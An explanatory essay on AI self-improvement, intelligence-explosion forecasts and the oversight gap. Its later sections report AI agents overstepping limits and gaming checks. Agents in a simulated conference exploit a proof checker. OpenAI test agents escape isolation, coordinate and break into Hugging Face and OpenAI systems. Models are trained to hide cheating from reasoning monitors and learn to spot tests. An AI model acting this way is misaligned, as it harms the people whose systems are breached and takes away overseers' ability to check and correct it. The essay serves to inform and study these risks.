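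Data can also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AI research is fairly similar, since an agent can change some code and measure the result, but biology often requires waiting for cells to grow.

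A shortage of chips would tie progress to the growth in chips rather than stop it, and the world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth requires money, electricity and permission to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist.

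### The slowest task sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of that work ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to nine, but the other ten don't change, so the project takes 19 days and goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it could go at most ten times as fast unless the other work also sped up.

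Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even if AI writes code 50 times as fast, AI research may not go 50 times as fast, because the slow part might be deciding what to try, finding out why a result looks odd, or getting a manager to approve more computing power.

The usual reply is that the slow part will keep shrinking. If AI learns to do half of the remaining ten days' work, the limit rises from ten times to 20, and if only one day is left, to 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model in which each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. A rising limit can prevent an explosion only if it rises too slowly. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce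 Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and three co-authors find that automation can in principle offset diminishing returns through feedback between fields of research and through the extra money that growth provides for more research. Chan and colleagues accept that argument but note that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

The same arithmetic applies to the software that AI improves. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of running a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cut the cost of that process by 90%, the total would fall by 45%, and no improvement to that process could cut the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI is bad at improving. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half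 of a chip's theoretical capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, suggests that AI agents are likely to stall on pretraining, because finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a long and expensive run. They should do well at finding better prompts, or better software for letting a model use tools, because they can try thousands of variations cheaply.

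Some steps also take time no matter who performs them. A frontier training run can last three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already pretrained, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training, but it's unclear how far this can go. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines how the time each loop takes affects growth, and finds that reaching infinite capability in a finite time is harder than recent economic models suggest.

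However, Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Suppose every generation takes three months, but the first doubles software efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight and the fourth by sixteen. After one year, software is about a thousand times as efficient. People would surely still call this an explosion, even though the loop never gets quicker.

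### Real research is messier than benchmarks

Ramez Naam is a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually very optimistic about technology. In September he calculated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". That puts the loop's present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is enough to sustain it. At 0.2, an improvement worth ten points leads to a further two, which lead to another 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. AI would contribute usefully to its own progress, but that progress would still depend on people continually adding money, chips and researchers.

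In his November essay, Naam focused on the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. METR's best-known chart shows how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time the task takes a human. Forecasters extend the chart to newer models with the rule of thumb that five more points on Epoch's index double the length of task AI completes 80% of the time. Naam compared the results with what OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on real tasks inside their companies.

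At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The estimates derived from Epoch's index were 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated task length by a factor of more than 100.

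Other evidence supports Naam's general point. Many benchmarks count a program as correct if it passes automatic tests, but real code also has to be clear and fit the rest of the project. METR found in March that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed such tests, according to a summary in its *Notes*. Developers have released better models since then, but automatic tests still miss much of what reviewers care about.

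Naam acknowledges that part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, but someone who knows the code well, as OpenAI's researchers know theirs, might be up to ten times as fast. If this familiarity accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap at OpenAI is about threefold.

Success rates matter too. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, which sounds much more impressive than completing 80% of 16-minute tasks. An 80% success rate is important when mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. If a researcher can quickly see whether an experiment ran properly, an agent that fails half the time may still save days of work.

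Even a large gap wouldn't last long if AI kept improving at the speed forecasters expect. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time on METR's benchmark at about three months. At that rate, real work would catch up with today's benchmark estimates in about 15 months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that real performance is improving far more slowly. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much less between June and October than forecasters' charts implied.

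That is a serious problem for the forecasts, but it rests on four months of data from one company. Researchers may also give better agents harder work. Someone who used to ask an agent to fix a small bug might now ask it to redesign an experiment. If both tasks would take a person an hour, the agent could become much more capable without its success rate changing.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks after Naam's September essay, suggests a stronger loop than he estimated. If Cotra is right that Anthropic's software research now goes about three times as fast, and its models have gained at least 16 index points since early 2025, each point has added at most 7% to research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, that gives the loop a strength of about 0.45. The loop would have to become a little over twice as strong to sustain itself, or three and a half times as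 strong if the newest internal models have gained 25 points rather than 16.

If the true speed-up of Anthropic's models is nearer 1.4, which was METR's figure when it included other developers' models, then by the same calculation the loop must become about four times as strong, which is close to Naam's range. OpenAI's report of a small change in its pace also fits Naam's view better than METR's. So he may have underestimated the loop at the company where it is strongest, but he seems to be right that it doesn't yet sustain itself, at least on average.

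The average could hide a recent change. In Anthropic's staff polls, productivity roughly doubled in the few months between Claude Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model in October. If fewer than about 4.5 index points separate those models, productivity rose by more than 15% per point. The polls are weak evidence, and research effort rises by less than productivity does, but a loop that was too weak over the past two years might recently have become strong enough.

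### The rest of the world takes time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", think that even rapid progress in the laboratory would change the world gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is usually the slowest. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been. They gained little until they rebuilt their factories around small motors attached to individual machines.

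Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives examples of how long new technologies can take to spread and raise productivity. Electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. Electricity's largest effects on productivity took 40 years to appear. Steam engines added 0.2% a year to productivity growth for two decades, then 0.38% a year for the next two.

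AI's economic effects have also been slow to appear so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Garicano's co-author Imas, who now studies the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, finds it striking that the economy has barely changed while AI agents have improved exponentially. He thinks part of the reason is that organisations do most economic work, and agents aren't yet good at cooperating. If he is right, the effects could arrive much faster once agents get better at it.

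Slow adoption may not slow the loop much, because the companies that build AI are also the first to use it. Their researchers can benefit without waiting for a hospital or a bank to reorganise. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration would most likely be narrow, in tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI company might make years of progress in months while most other businesses noticed little. Slow adoption would still slow the loop somewhat, since AI companies that earn less from customers have less to spend on chips.

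Safety testing and regulation can delay the benefits of AI for good reasons. A new drug needs clinical trials even if AI designed it in an afternoon. But these delays apply mainly to uses that people have to approve. OpenAI's agents, for example, could attack Hugging Face without anyone having to adopt them first.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether there will be an explosion. He wrote in his introduction that AI is improving so fast that by 2040 it will "look godlike" either way. By November, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he had come to doubt that AI safety debates should be about explosions at all. The growth model gives his doubt some support, since fully automated research could still bring very large gains with *r* below 1, only more slowly.

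## How soon do forecasters expect AI to take over AI research?

Researchers can use growth models to estimate how fast progress might go once AI does all the research, but not when AI might reach that point. Forecasters who give dates disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different events.

The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the *automated coder*, AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has to choose good experiments and understand the results. Later milestones are AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and then superintelligence. Different people use "AGI" to mean almost any of these.

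Forecasters can give very different dates even for events that sound the same. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about machines being able to take over every *occupation*, they gave 2116 as the date. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

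Many forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slowed it down, a SAR arriving in 2030 wouldn't prove a 2027 forecast wrong.

### The newest forecasts

In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would train a more powerful successor with no human involved, which would be strong recursion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Part of his evidence was a test in which AI has to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve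 a fourfold speed-up. AI does best at well-specified tasks like this one, and Clark acknowledged that it hadn't yet come up with anything as original as the transformer.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, changed many people's forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, now sees about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz doubts that a SAR will arrive in 2027, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

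Groups tend to give later dates than these individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute asks both a panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, reporting Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | None stated | December 2026, after METR |
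| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 November 2026, after METR |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 November 2026, after METR |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | November 2026, after METR |
| Metaculus | First "general AI" | Median October 2032 | None stated | July 2026, before METR |
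| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | June 2026, before METR |
| The Decoder, reporting Clark | AI that trains a better successor unaided | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated | May 2026, before METR |

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast at the AI Futures Project, a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the project's new update thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

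Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic and AI's share of it to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | When a SAR arrives |
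|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity | The boost that staff say they get from AI keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | Each extra point of AI capability speeds up software research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
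| Tom Davidson's simple growth model | A software explosion happens | Sometime in 2027 |
| The project's full model | AI is already speeding up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

To get the February date, Lifland and colleagues ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 estimate. They got a later date when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Filtering makes sense if the model is sound and the world happened to follow one of its unlikely paths. But the model gave less than a 4% chance to what apparently happened, so the model itself may be wrong, and the simulations that pass the filter could be wrong in other ways. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the miss but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

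The similarity of the six methods' answers should reassure us less than it seems to, because the methods share so much evidence. The full model depends directly on METR's estimates. The productivity and automation methods depend on Anthropic's reports about itself, and Davidson's model assumes the explosion that forecasters are trying to date. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the report could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

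The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the published test scores differently. He points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, as METR estimated, it would be making progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is no more than Ryan Greenblatt had expected. That would remove most of the surprise and much of the reason for moving the forecast.

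Shlegeris replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may be true, but outsiders can't verify it. METR has since gained some support. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced, although he still disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. Anthropic also told investors that it had crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

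Even without METR's report, Anthropic's figures imply a SAR in late 2027 or mid-2028, if they are accurate and the trends continue. The report gave Lifland, at least, enough confidence to move his median about three years earlier.

### The slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. Both dates are at least 20 years after 2027, but the event is much more demanding than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). People who expect an intelligence explosion think a SAR would quickly lead to AGI, so they may disagree with the panel mainly about what happens after AI research is automated.

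In July, Metaculus users' median forecast for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028, four years before their date for the full version. The full version must be able to assemble a complicated model car, which an AI researcher would never need to do. Both forecasts had moved much earlier over the years. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), the site's users thought in 2020 that AGI was about 50 years away.

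Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who doubt that language models alone can reach human-level intelligence, don't offer rival dates for a SAR. Marcus called the *AI 2027* scenario "a work of fiction", according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* in January. The same report quoted Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, who said many people had moved their estimates later over the previous year because AI was so uneven and real life so slow to change. By November many people were moving their estimates earlier.

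Either sceptic could be right about human-level intelligence and still be surprised by automated AI research. A system with a poor grasp of the physical world might be very good at improving software, because software is easy to test. LeCun's argument rules out a SAR only if designing better AI requires the kinds of understanding he says language models lack.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates coding and then research during 2027, which sets off an intelligence explosion. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI is out of human control by the end of 2027 and has killed almost everyone by 2030. In the other, people align AI, and power passes to a few dozen technology leaders and American officials.

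*AI 2027* was never quite a central forecast. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. His co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, expected it later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible futures.

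In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put fully automated coding three to five years later than its old one had, largely because it assumed that AI would help researchers less along the way. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, respectively.

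The forecast in the August update depends heavily on a few inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If each doubling took three and a half months, as one reading of Anthropic's surveys suggests, the date would be November 2027.

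The project has also compared the scenario with actual events. Early in 2026 it found that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) took this as a sign that AGI would take longer than expected. In August the project's estimate rose to 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% grade mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's contribution to research, the most important part of the scenario, was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted, by its authors' own estimate. One author replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. That is a success for *AI 2027*, but companies could earn a lot from AI that doesn't help design its successor.

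By METR's figures, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario. It may have gone from far behind to ahead within a year, since the models improved a lot, but both grades depend on estimates of a quantity that nobody can measure well. Naam also found a hundredfold gap between the scenario's task lengths and real work inside AI companies, which suggests that the scenario was far too fast.

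### Forecasters who were too slow, and some who were too fast

For the past year and a half, *AI 2027* has had a better record than people who expected slow progress on benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with what happened. His comparison was published in late October and doesn't depend on METR's assessment.

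| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
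| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders tended to be a little too optimistic. Todd thinks people would have forecast fairly well by assuming that anything leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

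Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians may need years to validate the result. In November Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Marcus had called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted something like this in 2025.

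Predictions that AI would replace people have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known public predictions and had settled five by September. Only one of the five had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted that radiologists would become obsolete, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, then changed the year to 2026. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 was also wrong, but in January 2026 the head of Claude Code said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. Much earlier, I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000.

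The ledger's sample is tiny, and highly publicized predictions are probably less accurate than average. Still, its results are compatible with Todd's. AI has often reached a given test score earlier than forecasters expected and changed people's jobs later than its promoters promised. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Taking over AI research is somewhere between passing a test and replacing a workforce, so it isn't obvious whether the record on test scores or the record on jobs is more relevant.

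### What a track record can show

A good record of forecasting benchmark results shows that someone has understood the recent trend. Todd, for example, says he went wrong in early 2025 by expecting the faster progress since 2024 to slow partway to its old rate. He had dropped that assumption by the end of the year, and his forecasts improved. But a SAR would matter because it could change the trend, and nobody has practice at predicting what happens after that.

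Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another, either. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that these systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. That result was about AI systems, but a SAR forecast that assumes no slowdown is also conditional, and the event it predicts has no precedent.

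A bad record is also limited evidence, because someone who predicts AGI every year will be wrong every year until it arrives. Musk's missed predictions are a good reason to ignore his dates, but we can infer very little from them about whether AI will take over research in 2027.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated that developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI in about 2050. Alexander's later review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she had been close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she had assumed, mainly because of one paper about image recognition, that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about four times as efficient at the first rate and about 240 times as efficient at the second. That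 one bad input made her forecast far too slow. The November forecasts also depend heavily on one input, METR's estimate, and an error there could just as easily have made them too fast.

Some of these forecasts can be checked much sooner than others. If nobody slows down and there is no SAR by the end of 2027, that will count against Lifland and colleagues. If there is still nothing close to one a year later, Mowshowitz will have been wrong as well. The median expert expects AGI in 2050. That forecast could be proved wrong much sooner if AGI arrives early, but we can't learn that it was too early until 2050.

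## Could self-improvement outrun the people who check it?

People could lose track of AI research well before AI does all of it. Dario Amodei has warned that if developers let AI build its successors too autonomously, it may improve faster than people can control or adjust to it. In the same statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build a series of frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

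Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could shrink the gap, because AI agents leave detailed records of their work and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. But people could also fall behind in several ways:

- There is too much work for them to review.
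- AI acts faster than they can respond.
- They can't follow its methods.
- Models recognise tests and behave differently in them.
- AI that trains and grades its successor passes on its own flaws.

Hiring more reviewers would reduce a backlog, but it wouldn't help anyone understand an unfamiliar training method.

### Too much work to review

Suppose a company runs 30,000 AI agents around the clock, and each makes one change an hour that someone should review. That adds up to 720,000 changes a day. The scenario is hypothetical, but the number of agents is realistic. Anthropic had about that many doing research and engineering at once on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026). If the company has 2,000 reviewers who each check 50 changes a day, they cover 100,000 changes, or about 14%, with less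 than ten minutes for each. Checking every change at that speed would require 14,400 reviewers.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. If reviewers pick changes at random and an agent makes the same mistake in ten changes, there is a 78% chance that someone looks at at least one of them. But if a single change could do serious damage, there is an 86% chance that nobody looks at it. Reviewers can improve these odds by concentrating on the riskiest changes, but they first need a way to find those among the 720,000.

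*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company under this kind of pressure. The company makes customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* (sets of proposed code changes) that each engineer completed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

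| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | – | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | – | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | – | 2.0 times as many |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but more than twice as many in total (the share multiplied by the volume). The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have hardly looked.

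The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, which is somewhat reassuring about their quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. A hidden flaw in the software that trains a frontier model could also matter much more than one in a customer-support tool.

Several AI reviewers may check work less independently than the same number of people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. They were still useful, since about 82% of the points that only AI raised were correct. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects that AI will end up reviewing academic papers written by AI, because people can't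 read as fast as AI writes.

### Events that move faster than people

Reviewers can also miss something important if it begins and ends between two checks. In September, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published an example in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They simulated a mathematics conference of 100 AI agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the technology site tbreak. The agents worked together on 71 unproved conjectures, and a program checked their proofs.

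The researchers had told the agents not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the checking program, and others copied its fake proofs from a shared library. Within 27 minutes no unsolved problems were left, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About a quarter of the agents audited the fakes, refused to take part or filed complaints. Some of the agents that cheated were reluctant at first and joined under competitive pressure, according to the paper's summary in Clark (2026), *Import AI 472*.

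One of the objectors sent the organisers a technical report with a proposed fix. Frontier reports that the conference had a channel for such complaints, but nobody was monitoring it and people read them only afterwards. This was a single experiment in an isolated system, so we can't generalise from the 14% of agents that cheated. It also doesn't show that people couldn't have stopped them, since the organisers could safely let the experiment run. But someone who read the complaints once an hour could easily have been too late.

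### The Hugging Face incident

Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The table compares what the agents did with what people knew. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the date Hugging Face shut the agents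 out from the blogger Philipp Dubach.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this, but the people who led the response in July didn't know how significant it was |
| 27 June | Used their message board to move through OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue |
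| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service, then set up a new message board after OpenAI rebuilt it | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and restarted its evaluations |
| 11 July | Entered Hugging Face's production systems | – |
| 13 July | Began another intrusion into OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Continued inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
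| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations and to connect its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they entered its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company spotted the intrusion largely with its own AI and found no sign of tampering with its public models. It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own a week after Hugging Face shut them out and nearly eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents breaking the rules.

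People were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it had already lost momentum by the morning of 12 July, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs. After 19 July, OpenAI locked away the main model's weights and delayed its frontier training.

In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A human supervisor would have had six minutes to find that message among tens of thousands and step in.

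### Was it just bad security?

One reading of the incident is that OpenAI was careless. It had deliberately run the evaluation with weaker safeguards than it gives customers, to find out what the models could do. It had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. Its staff also missed or dismissed several warnings. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT setup can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. On this reading, ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the harm, and people regained control once they understood what was happening.

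Much of that seems right, but OpenAI's claim about its monitors is weaker than it sounds. The company used what it had learned from the incident to improve them, so they were screening for behaviour it already knew about. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and did not assess its planned fixes. METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports.

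One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The agents were trying to get a better score, and people could stop them by closing accounts and ending runs. These measures may not work as well against more capable systems that are trying not to be stopped.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been a large improvement in July. But at DeepMind's simulated conference, fake proofs used up every remaining problem in 27 minutes, so a team that met the 30-minute deadline could still act too late. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns that need no human decision.

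### Methods and reasoning that people can't follow

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer can't check work they don't understand. Chan and colleagues worry that AI research might come to rely on mathematics nobody has seen before, and that people who stop writing code will lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

People can sometimes check a result without understanding it, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof written in Lean. But somebody has to make sure that the checking program is sound, and most changes to a training method don't come with a proof. Researchers have to judge these changes by their effects, some of which may appear only much later.

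For now, people can also see what a model is doing by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that today's models usually write out before they act. This text can be frank enough that people don't need a sophisticated monitor to spot suspicious behavior. During training, one OpenAI agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and wrote, "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

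Training can teach a model to stop revealing its intentions in its reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but no longer wrote down that it meant to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports similar concealment in an experiment that penalised only the model's final actions. A monitor can help companies catch bad behaviour, but it may stop working if they also train the model to satisfy it.

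Reasoning could also become hard to read even if a model isn't trying to hide anything. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote "Need respect JAN hold", which makes sense only to someone who knows that JAN was another agent that had asked the others to wait. OpenAI now requires this kind of monitoring whenever models of GPT-6 Astra's class use tools, so if Astra's reasoning became harder to read, one of its main safeguards would be weaker.

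### Tests that models recognise as tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently after release. Chan and colleagues say that frontier models increasingly recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour, so tests could make them look better aligned than they are.

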